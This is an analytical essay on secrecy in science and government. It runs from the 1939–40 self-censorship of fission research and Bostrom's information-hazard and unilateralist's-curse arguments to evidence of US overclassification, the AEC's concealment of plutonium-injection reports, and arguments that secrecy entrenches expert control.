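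On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was realistic. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart credits the French paper with setting off official research programmes in both countries. This is good evidence that a single publication can speed up a rival's work, although German scientists had discovered fission themselves and were very unlikely to ignore it for long.

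The physicists tried again after war broke out. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on nuclear reactors. In April he took the question to the government's uranium committee, where an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. A month later Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would create a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. But on 15 June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process Turner had described, because they had not seen its connection with fission.

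Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already begun writing to journal editors on his own initiative, and within weeks a committee he chaired was reading American papers on fission before publication. The committee cleared harmless papers and sent the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates.

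This episode supports the defenders better than any government programme could, because the people who imposed the secrecy were the ones who lost by it. Szilard even suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. But the secrecy also had drawbacks. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* reports that a Soviet expert noticed how few American articles on the atomic nucleus were appearing and inferred that the United States had made the subject secret. It also concludes that two of the most secretive people involved, Breit and the uranium committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, probably delayed the American bomb significantly. Briggs had failed to pass on a British report that a bomb was feasible.

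### What the graphite secret was worth

The most famous result the physicists withheld was about graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher absorption. The Germans gave up graphite for heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart concluded that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

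Historians now have good reason to doubt this. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) translated the German wartime reports and recalculated the measurements with modern data. They found that both sides had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi's 1940 figure for neutron absorption was close to the modern one, but almost certainly by mistake, and a repeat of the experiment in 1942 gave a result more than 50% higher. Bothe was right that his graphite was unsuitable, because it contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

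Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron three months after Bothe's test. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but thought making purer carbon was practically impossible. Coke, the raw material for graphite, was also needed to make steel and was in desperately short supply. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure coke made from Pennsylvania oil. Park and colleagues therefore call the German choice a rational response to shortages and wartime priorities.

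An American figure published in spring 1940 would still have reached Germany before Bothe's test, and might have made him suspect impurities sooner, but it could not have supplied the coke. In *The German Uranium Project*, Bethe (2000) adds that the German scientists were trying to produce electric power and that Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, did not work on bombs. If so, Turner's paper was perhaps more dangerous to publish than the American figure, because it gave a country at war a reason to want a reactor.

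Szilard could not have known about the German coke supply, so a fair judgement of his decision has to use the odds as he saw them. On that basis, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI, concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation". It added that this may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The case for Szilard's caution still holds, but the graphite story is weak evidence that secrecy changed the course of the war.

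### Information hazards and the least cautious publisher

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named the general danger in *Information Hazards*, defining an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom calls detailed information such as a weapon design a data hazard. A general idea can also be dangerous, because a capable team can work out the details, and so can a demonstration that something is possible. He also describes an attention hazard, in which drawing notice to information already in print increases the risk. Someone looking for a way to do harm has many possibilities to search through, and publicity can narrow the search.

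In 1979 Bethe and Kidder disagreed about whether other countries would ever put the published pieces of the hydrogen bomb together. But trying to keep an idea secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. The Soviet expert who noticed the gap in American journals made this kind of inference.

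Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to dangerous information is to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms and ignorance has dangers of its own. People can also respond to a hazard without censoring anything, for example by putting less effort into discovering or spreading that kind of information.

Secrecy is harder to keep when several people can each publish the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined a group whose members all want the best for the world and each make an honest but imperfect estimate of whether publishing would be good. If publishing is a bad idea, most of them will probably see this, but the information still gets out if one person misjudges it, so the person with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone.

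Suppose the true value of publishing is −1, and each person publishes if their own estimate of that value is positive. If the estimates contain normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone would wrongly publish about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five. Nobody in the model is reckless or selfish, so better motives would not solve the problem.

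Bostrom and colleagues include the *Progressive* case among their examples, although they say it may be too soon to know whether publishing was a mistake. Joliot's refusal fits the model better in one way, because a single group undid a plan that several others had accepted, but it departs from the model because his group acted partly for credit and funding, not only for the common good. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would be less willing to act alone. They could share their reasoning, take a vote, follow existing laws or institutions, or publish only if they estimate the value of publishing to be well above zero. Fermi followed the principle when he accepted the majority's wish in March 1939, and Breit's committee later turned the same idea into a procedure.

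The same mathematics also works against secrecy. If any one of several people can block a release, the most pessimistic of them decides. In 1946 some members of the House wanted to require a unanimous vote of the five-member Atomic Energy Commission before any release. Under the same assumptions, if releasing a document had a true value of +1, at least one of the five would wrongly block it 58 per cent of the time.

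Bostrom and colleagues also admit that it is not at all clear that following their principle throughout history would have done more good than harm, since people who defied their contemporaries were responsible for much of what now counts as progress. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with the necessary clearance, for example, presumably did not think he should leak the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, takes this admission as a reason to reject their conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues answer their own objection by suggesting that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that a larger group of voters, including outsiders, might have approved Ellsberg's leak, though this second answer works only if the outsiders know enough to vote.

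### The argument as a rule

Neither Warren nor Bostrom wrote the argument as a formula, but a simple one captures it. Withhold the information when

(1 − q) × Δp × H > C

H is the harm the catastrophe would cause, and Δp is how much publication would raise its chance if dangerous users had no other way to learn the information. The variable q is the chance that they would learn it anyway. Secrecy prevents nothing in that case, so only the remaining 1 − q counts. C is the harm done by withholding, mainly the loss of outsiders' criticism and correction, which occurs whether or not secrecy works.

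Suppose H is 1,000,000 and C is 200, measured in the same unit, and Δp is 0.001. If q is 0.5, the left side is 0.5 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 500, which is more than C, so the rule favours withholding. If q is 0.9, the left side is 100 and the rule favours publishing. The two sides are equal when q is 0.8.

In these terms, Kidder's q was close to 1 and Bethe's was much lower. The formula also complicates the problem of the least cautious publisher. If many people have independently found the same thing, one of them is more likely to publish by mistake, but a dangerous user is also more likely to find it without their help. An author who alone knows something has the strongest reason to keep quiet. Because q usually rises with time, a decision to withhold can be right at first and wrong later.

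### When the harm has no upper limit

Warren weighed a lost freedom against the death of everyone, and reasoned that only the mistake that took away freedom could be corrected. Taken literally, this comparison makes H unlimited. The left side of the rule is then also unlimited whenever Δp is above zero and q is below 1, and no finite C can outweigh it. Suppose the chance that dangerous users already know a fact is 99.9 per cent, and that publication would add one chance in a billion. With H at 1,000,000, the left side is one millionth and the case for publishing is overwhelming, but with H unlimited, the same fact must stay secret.

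Nobody can prove that q is exactly 1 or that Δp is exactly zero, so the rule would never permit release. It would cover much ordinary physics and biology as well as bomb designs. Evidence that a secret had leaked would make no difference as long as some doubt remained. Warren did not go this far, since he spent much of his opinion on whether the article's ideas were already public. But his comparison of the two mistakes left out the probability of catastrophe, and without it the comparison supports keeping almost anything secret.

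Treating H as unlimited also undermines the argument for secrecy. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the staff of *The Progressive* believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by letting a security elite set nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. If there is any chance they were right, withholding information also adds to the risk of nuclear war, and C becomes unlimited too. The rule then compares two infinities and gives no answer.

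Defenders of secrecy have a stronger argument if they treat the harm H as very large but finite. Bostrom wrote only that the most extreme risks "can deserve substantial concern" even if they are very unlikely and remote, which is compatible with thinking a small enough risk is worth taking. The hydrogen bomb case does not need an unlimited H either, since one more country getting the weapon sooner is a grave harm but far less than human extinction.

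### Who supplies the numbers

When H is finite, the decision depends on the estimates of q and Δp, and small changes in them can reverse it. The table keeps H at 1,000,000 and C at 200.

| q | Δp | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | Withhold |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 100 | Publish |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 300 | Withhold |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 150 | Publish |

An official who thinks the added risk is three in a thousand and a critic who thinks it is one in a thousand can both follow the rule correctly and reach opposite decisions. The official can usually see evidence that the critic can't. Estimating Δp requires knowing what the information would let a reader do, and estimating q requires knowing what foreign laboratories have already discovered. In 1979 Warren's estimates of the harm came largely from the Secretaries of State and Defense and from Bethe's affidavit.

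Insiders may also have a stake in the answer. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's claim that for many insiders access to classified information is "the chief source of their power". This can matter even if insiders are honest, because it is enough for them to estimate Δp a little high and q a little low. They may also put C too low, because they rarely hear the criticism that secrecy prevents.

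The defenders' best reply is that outsiders' estimates are no better. In 1939 Fermi, Bohr and Joliot's group all thought that an atomic bomb was unlikely for many years, if it was possible at all. They were picturing a device containing tons of natural uranium, and nobody had seriously considered separating out the rare isotope that a bomb needs. They were among the best physicists in the world, but without that idea they could not judge the danger. The two Berkeley physicists who published in June 1940 did not know that their paper bore on a weapon. Defenders can add that insiders are not always biased towards secrecy. Bostrom sketches two responses to information hazards without choosing between them. In the first, less prejudiced outsiders would help decide which research to promote, because scholars are likely to favour their own field. Szilard and Turner could have advanced their careers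 by publishing, which makes their estimates of the danger more believable than those of an official whose authority depends on the secret.

Defenders also argue that caution makes sense when the estimates are so uncertain, because a paper wrongly withheld can still be published later. This is the soundest part of Warren's reasoning, and it does not require an unlimited H. But it assumes that somebody with access will review the decision, since outsiders can't ask for a paper they don't know exists. Breit planned for this by promising authors eventual publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act set no date for secrecy to end.

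## The case that classification is needed but overused

The Tolman Committee, which advised General Groves on declassification in November 1945, thought that facts worth hiding in the short run should be released in the long run, meaning within years, not decades. A presidential panel, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, later examined what had become of some of those facts. According to *Chapter 13* of its 1995 report, information that was "born secret" often stayed secret.

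Reformers accept that some knowledge is dangerous and that governments must withhold it. They object to overclassification, which means keeping information secret when its release would do no serious harm, or for longer than the harm lasts. Most of their evidence concerns the ordinary military, diplomatic and intelligence secrets that officials classify under a presidential order. The audit and appeal statistics cover those secrets, not Restricted Data. The clearest documents about why officials overclassify come from the Atomic Energy Commission, but they concern medical reports, not weapon designs.

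### Regulation that nobody publishes

After the Cold War, Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), usually called the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its twelve members included the conservative senator Jesse Helms and former CIA director John Deutch.

The commission's best-known idea is that secrecy is a form of government regulation. When the government regulates how citizens behave, it has to tell them the rules. Moynihan pointed out in *Chairman's Foreword* that under secrecy, nobody tells citizens what they may not know. They cannot see how far the regulation extends, and often do not realise that it applies to them.

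Moynihan compared this with how Congress had restrained other agencies. The *Federal Register* began printing regulations in 1935, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 let citizens question rules and challenge them in court, and the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 opened many government files. But *A Culture of Secrecy*, part of a historical appendix to the commission's report, explains that the 1946 Act exempted military and foreign affairs. That year Congress also passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a large new body of secrets that citizens could not challenge in the same way.

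Moynihan wanted a statute to do for secrecy what the Administrative Procedure Act had done for regulation. Under the commission's draft, officials could classify information only if they could show a need to protect it for national security. They would have to weigh that need against the public benefit of disclosure, and leave the information unclassified if they had significant doubt. The president would publish the procedures in the *Federal Register* for comment, and nobody could use the statute to withhold information from Congress. A national centre would coordinate declassification, and secrecy would have time limits.

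Automatic secrecy for nuclear information comes from a law passed in 1946, so legislation alone does not ensure the restraint on officials that Moynihan hoped for. He himself noted that almost no statute governed classification "apart from atomic energy matters", and he cited the Department of Energy's "Born Classified" material as an example of the habit of starting from secrecy. The commission's case therefore rests more on the content of its draft law, especially the duty to weigh public benefit and the rule for cases of doubt, than on having a law.

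### Why officials withhold too much

Reformers mostly blame overclassification on incentives. People will ask who approved a release that helps an enemy, but hardly anyone can find out that an official has withheld a harmless document, and those who do can rarely show what harm the secrecy did. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments described the same temptation, noting that secrecy may bring benefits at once and harm later.

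An official applying the rule for withholding, (1 − q) × Δp × H > C, can withhold too much without exaggerating the danger, because very little of C, the harm done by withholding, falls on the official. In one of the earlier examples the left side was 100 and C was 200, so the rule favoured publishing. An official who fears full blame for a harmful release but feels only a tenth of the loss from secrecy compares 100 with 20 and withholds.

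Moynihan added that secrets are useful to the organisations that hold them. An agency will trade a secret for another agency's, or use it to get into a meeting. Officials may also pay more attention to information because it is secret. In spring 1960 the researcher Lloyd Free surveyed 1,000 Cubans and concluded that they were unlikely to abandon Fidel Castro. Government agencies received his public report, but a year later the United States backed an invasion at the Bay of Pigs that depended on a popular revolt. Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if somebody had classified it. He could not prove that, and the planners may have had other reasons to ignore it.

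His best example of hoarding is VENONA, the Army project that deciphered Soviet spies' messages. The Army shared the results with the FBI from 1948 but did not tell the CIA until 1952, apparently because it did not trust the new agency. The project's official historians found no definitive evidence that anyone told President Truman. But Moscow learned of the project in 1948 from William Weisband, an American cipher clerk. From 1949, the Soviet spy Kim Philby also received summaries of the translations as a British liaison officer in Washington. By then, secrecy was keeping the facts from Americans who were arguing bitterly over how many spies there had been.

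The official historians thought continued secrecy was "not illogical", since the country was fighting in Korea and its commanders would not have wanted to give up any advantage in codebreaking. Protecting the codebreaking is a fair defence of the secrecy up to 1950, when the government discovered Weisband. That defence is harder to accept after that, even with a war on, because officials then had reason to think Moscow already knew about the codebreaking.

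VENONA also counts against a simple version of the incentive argument, in which officials overclassify because they are punished for disclosing information but not for withholding it. The government never prosecuted Weisband, because a trial would have exposed its sources. Moynihan wrote of the whole system that "there were no sanctions for disclosure", and he quoted a deputy secretary of state saying that sensitive discussions stay off paper because papers leak. Junior staff stamp documents, while senior officials avoid writing them. Reformers are probably right that officials are blamed more for releasing information than for withholding it, but they rely on examples and common sense rather than a count of punishments.

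### Estimates by people who had seen the files

Outsiders cannot sample secret documents, so the simplest evidence of overuse is the word of officials who have read them. In June 1993, after a Senate committee on missing American servicemen had gone through thousands of classified documents, Senator John Kerry estimated that no more than "a couple of hundred" pages had any current importance as secrets. He added that more often than not the government had classified the documents, or kept them classified, to hide politically damaging information.

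Kerry had seen the papers, which gives his view some weight. But they all concerned a single subject, he relied on his impression rather than a count, and his word "current" leaves open whether the secrecy was justified when it began. He also gave people without access no way to check his judgement about motive.

In 1995, officials made 21,871 original decisions to classify information as Top Secret, the level for information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage". They made another 374,244 derivative decisions, which reuse information that is already classified. Moynihan cited these figures as evidence of overclassification because he thought no one could believe there were some 400,000 such secrets in one year.

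The total number of classification decisions in 1995 does not show that there were that many separate secrets, and there probably were not. A derivative decision may repeat an existing secret in a new memo, so the total can count one secret many times. The 1995 figures include about 17 derivative decisions for each original one. They measure how often officials classify information, but someone has to read a document to learn whether classifying it was a mistake.

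Officials responsible for classification now concede that it is overused, though they do not estimate by how much. In August 2025 Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, told the president that overclassification was a longstanding, systemic problem that damaged public trust and put national security at risk. Thomas has no obvious reason to exaggerate the system's failings, though he was also asking for money to modernise it.

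### Audits and appeals

Thomas's letter introduces the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). In fiscal year 2024, the Office's inspectors visited five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 per cent of the 161 classified documents they read.

The errors the Office describes are mostly clerical, so they are a poor measure of overclassification. The most common was a missing list of sources. Others included mistakes in naming the person who classified a document or the source of the classification, and in stating how long the secrecy lasts. Only a wrong duration could keep something secret too long, and the Office did not say whether the incorrect durations were too long or too short. Four of the five agencies also mainly used other agencies' secrets, so the sample reveals little about the agencies that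 create most of them.

The Office reviewed nine classification guides, the documents that tell staff what to classify and why, from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It found only one without a defect. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader, which encourages cautious employees to classify when in doubt. At one agency with a sound guide, none of the employees the inspectors interviewed had heard of it. The Office raised the defects with the official responsible and suggested corrections, a mild response compared with what can follow a leak.

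The best numerical evidence of overclassification comes from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. A member of the public can ask an agency to declassify a document, appeal within the agency if it refuses, and then take the case to the panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the national security adviser's staff. When the panel overrules an agency, officials who can read the secret and have strong institutional reasons to protect it have decided that the agency was wrong to withhold it.

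| Panel's decision, fiscal 2024 | Documents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified in full | 20 | 140 |
| Declassified in part | 6 | 258 |
| Kept secret | 7 | 38 |
| Total | 33 | 436 |

The panel released all or part of 26 of the 33 documents, or 79 per cent. It released 32 per cent of the pages in full, and the published figures do not show how much of the 258 partly released pages remained blacked out. The documents are also not a random sample, because they came from people who pursued a request through two refusals and probably chose papers they had reason to think harmless.

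The age of the documents also matters. One of the appeals concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and another concerned military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. A decision to release the Laos papers more than sixty years later shows that they stayed secret after the reason for classifying them had passed, and that the agency failed to recognize this when someone asked for them. It does not show that an official was wrong to classify them in 1961.

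The panel decided only 14 appeals that year and closed another 44 without a ruling, while 34 new ones arrived. About 1,200 were waiting. At those rates the backlog would last about fifty years, so the panel is unlikely to correct an agency's wrongful refusal soon. Employees with access can also challenge a classification from inside, but only one such challenge reached the panel that year. It came from the National Security Agency, and the panel upheld the classification but required more precise markings.

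Counts of classification activity and spending figures are of limited use. infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016), a notice on a library news site, gives 53,425 original classification decisions in fiscal 2015, up 14 per cent on the year before, but the Office's latest report contains no such count. One agency claimed to have created hundreds of classified documents, but most of those it counted were email replies and forwards. The Office does collect spending figures, but calls them too erratic to support reliable conclusions. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $714 million in 2022, $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the Office could not tell whether the spending or only the accounting had changed.

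### The radiation papers

These figures don't show why officials overclassify, but a small set of Atomic Energy Commission papers from 1947 does, because the officials wrote down their reasons. During the 1940s, doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it, with no expectation that it would help the patients. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of these patients because it disclosed nothing that the existing rules protected.

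*The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, reconstructs what followed. On 28 February 1947, a declassification officer at the new Commission called the report the "most dangerous" of those under review. The officer thought its coldly scientific tone would make a poor impression on the public and that, without proper consent papers, it exposed the government to "a devastating lawsuit". In March, the chief of the medical division agreed with the public relations staff that releasing it would be unwise, mainly for legal reasons, and the Commission reclassified the report.

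On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood made this a general instruction. In a memo to H. A. Fidler, the Commission's declassification chief, he wrote that the Commission should release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that such documents should be classified secret. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) printed the wording when the committee made the papers public. For decades, officials had said the secrecy served only national security.

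In July the directors of the biology and health divisions at Argonne, one of whom had helped write the report, advised that releasing it would not harm the national interest. The Commission refused again because the experiments had no therapeutic purpose. By then its general manager, Carroll Wilson, had required in letters that experiments on patients offer some prospect of benefit and that doctors certify in writing that the patients were willing. All seventeen plutonium injections given before his letters failed these conditions. The Commission then used the same conditions, which were meant to protect patients, to decide which experiments it could reveal, and this helped keep the earlier experiments secret.

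The secrecy also did some harm to safety. In 1950 the scientists produced a fuller report on the injections, and its data became the basis for widely used precautions against plutonium. The Commission kept the report from the public until 1971.

However, the committee found very few cases after about 1950 in which the government classified the existence of research on human subjects, and doctors published some radiation experiments openly at the time. A 1951 executive order limited classification stamps to national security matters but left separate statutory powers unchanged. Even so, in the early 1970s officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to keep details of the injections secret.

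### Carelessness or self-interest

Defenders of classification can reply that high error rates are evidence only of carelessness, since large organisations mislabel things and an overworked employee who copies an old marking is not hiding a scandal. The Oversight Office's findings mostly support this reply. Nobody gains by leaving out a list of sources, and the inspectors met officials who had held the power to classify for nearly fifteen years without using it, which suggests neglect more than ambition. The appeals panel's reversals could also have happened because agency staff no longer remembered why something was secret.

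The radiation papers do not fit this account. Several officials considered the same report over several months, and the Commission overruled colleagues who saw no danger in it. Until at least April 1949, the Commission also had a procedure for public relations and insurance staff to review medical research before declassification. In February 1948 the insurance branch worried that one report might "arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, though it did not predict unjustified damage to the Commission's interests.

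A more sympathetic reading, which the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments pointed out in the notes to *Chapter 13*, is that officials may have believed an adverse effect on public opinion was itself a threat to national security. The Commission was new, and its leaders thought the country's defence depended on programmes that a scandal might stop.

The surviving records make this hard to accept as the main motive. The officer who blocked the report in February wrote about a lawsuit and its publicity, and when Argonne's directors raised the question of national interest, the Commission answered on other grounds. Even if the sympathetic reading is right, it is still troubling, because any criticism of a weapons programme would count as a danger to the nation and officials could hide their mistakes in good conscience. The committee allowed for good intentions, but judged that the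 secrecy, "however well motivated", and the later failures to deal honestly with the public had probably done more harm than the radiation. The passage is quoted in *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics.

Officials at the agency that controlled Restricted Data kept information secret for self-interested reasons, despite a public promise that this would not happen. One group of medical files is not enough to establish how common the practice was or is. The lack of equally frank memos from later years does little to settle the question, because the rules now forbid classifying information to prevent embarrassment, and anyone who did so would have good reason not to write it down.

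### What became of the proposals

Congress and the executive branch have repeatedly studied overclassification. The first inquiry created by statute, the Commission on Government Security, warned in 1957 that overclassification was slowing science. Yet its main legislative proposal would have made secrecy stricter by punishing people outside government who knowingly disclosed classified information. Later reviews focused more directly on reform but had little more success.

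| Review | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Government Security, 1957 | Punish outsiders for knowing disclosure | Never seriously considered |
| Joint Security Commission, 1994 | Restructure the three levels of classification | The 1995 executive order kept all three |
| Moynihan Commission, 1997 | A statute limiting classification | An executive order still governed the system in 2025 |
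| National Security Council review, from 2022 | Overhaul the rules on classified and other sensitive information | No new policies by the end of fiscal 2024 |

A simple count of adopted recommendations would be misleading, because even the reviewers disagreed about what had been adopted. A 1996 commission on intelligence reported that President Clinton's 1995 order had enacted the Joint Security Commission's classification proposal. Moynihan corrected this in a footnote, noting that the order had left out the proposed restructuring.

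Some things improved. In the mid-1990s, 1,336 officials held delegated authority to make original Top Secret decisions, and in fiscal 2024 agencies reported 694. The Oversight Office still thinks many people with classification authority do not need it. The National Security Agency released the VENONA records with the Moynihan Commission's encouragement. Under the Department of Energy's 2018 regulation on nuclear information, the department's classification director is not to classify information when the need is in significant doubt, and the commission's draft would have required something similar for other secrets.

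The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (28 May 2026) records no new statute or executive order on classification. The board, which advises the president and Congress, spent the year studying overclassification, structural reform and the use of AI to speed up reviews. It also asked for the release of a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence presidents received on al-Qaeda in the three years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks had wanted the public to see it.

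## The case that secrecy makes expert control permanent

Reformers would be satisfied if officials released every harmless document and withheld only facts that someone could use to do serious harm. Other critics would still object. They argue that, even if nobody were hiding a scandal, outsiders could not tell whether the people who hold dangerous knowledge were doing their job well, and could not prepare anyone else to do it. Control that outsiders can neither properly judge nor take over is called entrenchment.

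In 1953 the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that "elite rule is an inevitable by-product of secrecy". Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of Wellerstein's history, quotes the remark along with Dahl's reason, which is that the people who effectively influence a policy can hardly outnumber those with the information to act. This argument applies even if the officials are honest. Max Weber's account of bureaucracy suggests why good motives would not help much. The anthology *The Anthropology of the State* summarises that account as describing a system of impersonal procedures and rules that extends well beyond the state. An official who won't discuss a secret with a critic is usually following such a rule, and a private company can adopt the same one.

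### How insiders come to choose their judges

The German sociologist Georg Simmel wrote in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* (1906) that all relationships between people depend on their knowing something about each other. A merchant knows that a trading partner wants to buy cheaply and sell at a high price, and can deal with him on that basis. Citizens also have to know something about officials before they can sensibly trust or dismiss them.

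When the relevant facts are secret, the government decides who gets a clearance to learn them, and the organisation that holds them decides, under the need-to-know rule, which ones each cleared person sees. This gives insiders a large say in who can judge them.

Insiders can easily dismiss a critic who lacks clearance. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written for people who classify information at the Department of Energy, describes their usual defence, that others would agree with them if they knew what the insiders knew. In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that, according to the chapter, would have given the Defense Department control over some unclassified information in civilian databases. The man said to be its principal author justified it by citing a foreign threat and added, "I can't reveal the particulars of that threat, but it is expanding daily." He may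 have been right, but outsiders could not tell from his statement whether he was exaggerating.

Secrecy can also make insiders less willing to listen to outsiders. In late 1968 Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government, asked Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked for the Pentagon and the research organisation RAND, for advice on Vietnam. Ellsberg warned him about the fifteen or twenty special clearances he would soon receive. Kissinger would first be exhilarated, then feel like a fool for having criticised presidents without knowing what they knew. After about two weeks, he would start to think everyone without the clearances was a fool, and he would need two or three years to learn that secret information is often wrong. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's book *Secrets*.

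Ellsberg warned Kissinger that whenever an uncleared person gave him advice, he would wonder whether that person would say the same after reading the secret files. Ellsberg said that people find this so tiring that they "just stop listening". Because they also have to lie about what they know, they start treating outsiders as people to manipulate. He said Kissinger might "become something like a moron", unable to learn even from people with far more experience than he had.

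In Dahl's account outsiders lack information, whereas in Ellsberg's they have useful knowledge that insiders no longer take in. Ellsberg's evidence is personal, and he published it after becoming famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers. His account is more believable because he said he had seen the same change in himself. He also thought the change partly wears off, since officials eventually discover the limits of their information, though by then many may be close to leaving office.

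In July 1971, Bator, a Harvard professor of political economy, wrote to Kissinger after hearing that the White House might respond to Ellsberg's leak by withdrawing outsiders' clearances (Bator 1971). He warned that the cost to the country could be "very large indeed", because the government needed to be able to consult the right outsiders at short notice, which as a general rule meant keeping their clearances more or less up to date. Even while arguing for outside advice, he took it for granted that the useful advisers would be people the government had already cleared.

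### Hidden errors and new recruits

Specialists all over the world can review openly published research, but a secret report reaches a small group of readers, and according to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, none of them may have the expertise to review it properly. The chapter quotes a 1972 *Harvard Law Review* article, which warned that the only people who understand a new weapon may have a vested interest in it, and that Congress may then have to accept their word. The chapter's oldest example is the British navy's choice of a gun-aiming system in 1912 and 1913. Secrecy was a major reason the navy picked an inferior system, which harmed it severely at the Battle of Jutland.

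*Removing Knowledge*, by the historian of science Peter Galison (2004), gives more recent examples. The United States spent $2.7 billion on the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, a secret programme that never worked, and $3.9 billion on a missile that he also calls unworkable. He argues that the atomic-powered aeroplane and the X-ray laser rested on "a doomed set of assumptions about science and technology" and could not have survived open international review. Governments also waste billions on unclassified projects, and Galison does not compare his cases with these, so his list does not show how much of the waste secrecy caused.

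Courts also have trouble finding insiders' errors. In 1988 and 1989 prosecutors dropped some of the charges against Oliver North, a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal, because documents they needed as evidence were classified. Since 1974 judges have been able to read classified documents privately when someone sues for their release. But predicting the harm from a disclosure is speculative, and judges usually defer to the agency. As of 1986 no federal appeals court had upheld, on the merits, a lower court's finding that an agency's classification claim was wrong. In 1995 one did uphold an order for the FBI to release documents.

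Anyone who hopes to replace the insiders has to learn the subject from them, because part of this knowledge was never written down. Shapin borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between "knowing that", which covers facts and theories, and "knowing how", the practical skill of making and operating things. Know-how exists in people and organisations, so a newcomer mostly learns it by working beside someone who already has it. In a secret field, that means passing the insiders' checks and working under their rules.

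Secrecy also discourages people from applying. The Atomic Energy Commission complained in 1949 that many scientists were reluctant to join its projects because they expected to be unable to publish. A 1970 Defense Department report found that highly classified laboratories had increasing difficulty recruiting the most capable people. Insiders therefore face fewer rivals, but they may also become worse at the work.

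A researcher can accept a clearance and remain outside the organisation, but it restricts what he can publish. Wellerstein never sought one for his history of nuclear secrecy because it would have given the government a right to censor his book. Conner, in *Secrecy, Science, and the National Security State*, quotes his reason: "If I can't tell anyone what I know, what's the point in knowing it?" A historian without clearance can publish everything he finds but will miss some of what matters, which he might learn with clearance and be unable to tell his readers.

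### What the public gets to see

Insiders also decide what to release, which shapes how outsiders see them. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, and more than 103,000 copies had sold by the end of 1946. The authorities chose material that they thought other scientists already knew or would soon learn, or that another country would not need to build a bomb. Much of this was physics. Roebke (2021), in *To the Grave*, another review of Wellerstein's book, points out that Smyth gave physicists most of the credit partly because their contribution was no longer the sensitive part. His readers learned less about the engineering and industry the project also depended on, because those details were still secret.

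Galison describes classification as a systematic removal of knowledge, "the art of nontransmission". To hide a fact, classifiers have to understand what makes it valuable and what readers could infer from the facts around it. Removing only the critical fact often fails because skilled readers can work it out from what is left. Classifiers therefore tend to remove whole subjects, which leaves too many secrets to manage. In 1995 the National Research Council, working with the Department of Energy, estimated that the Department had about 280 million pages of classified documents. Its reviewers would have needed 9,000 years to read them, even with no new pages added.

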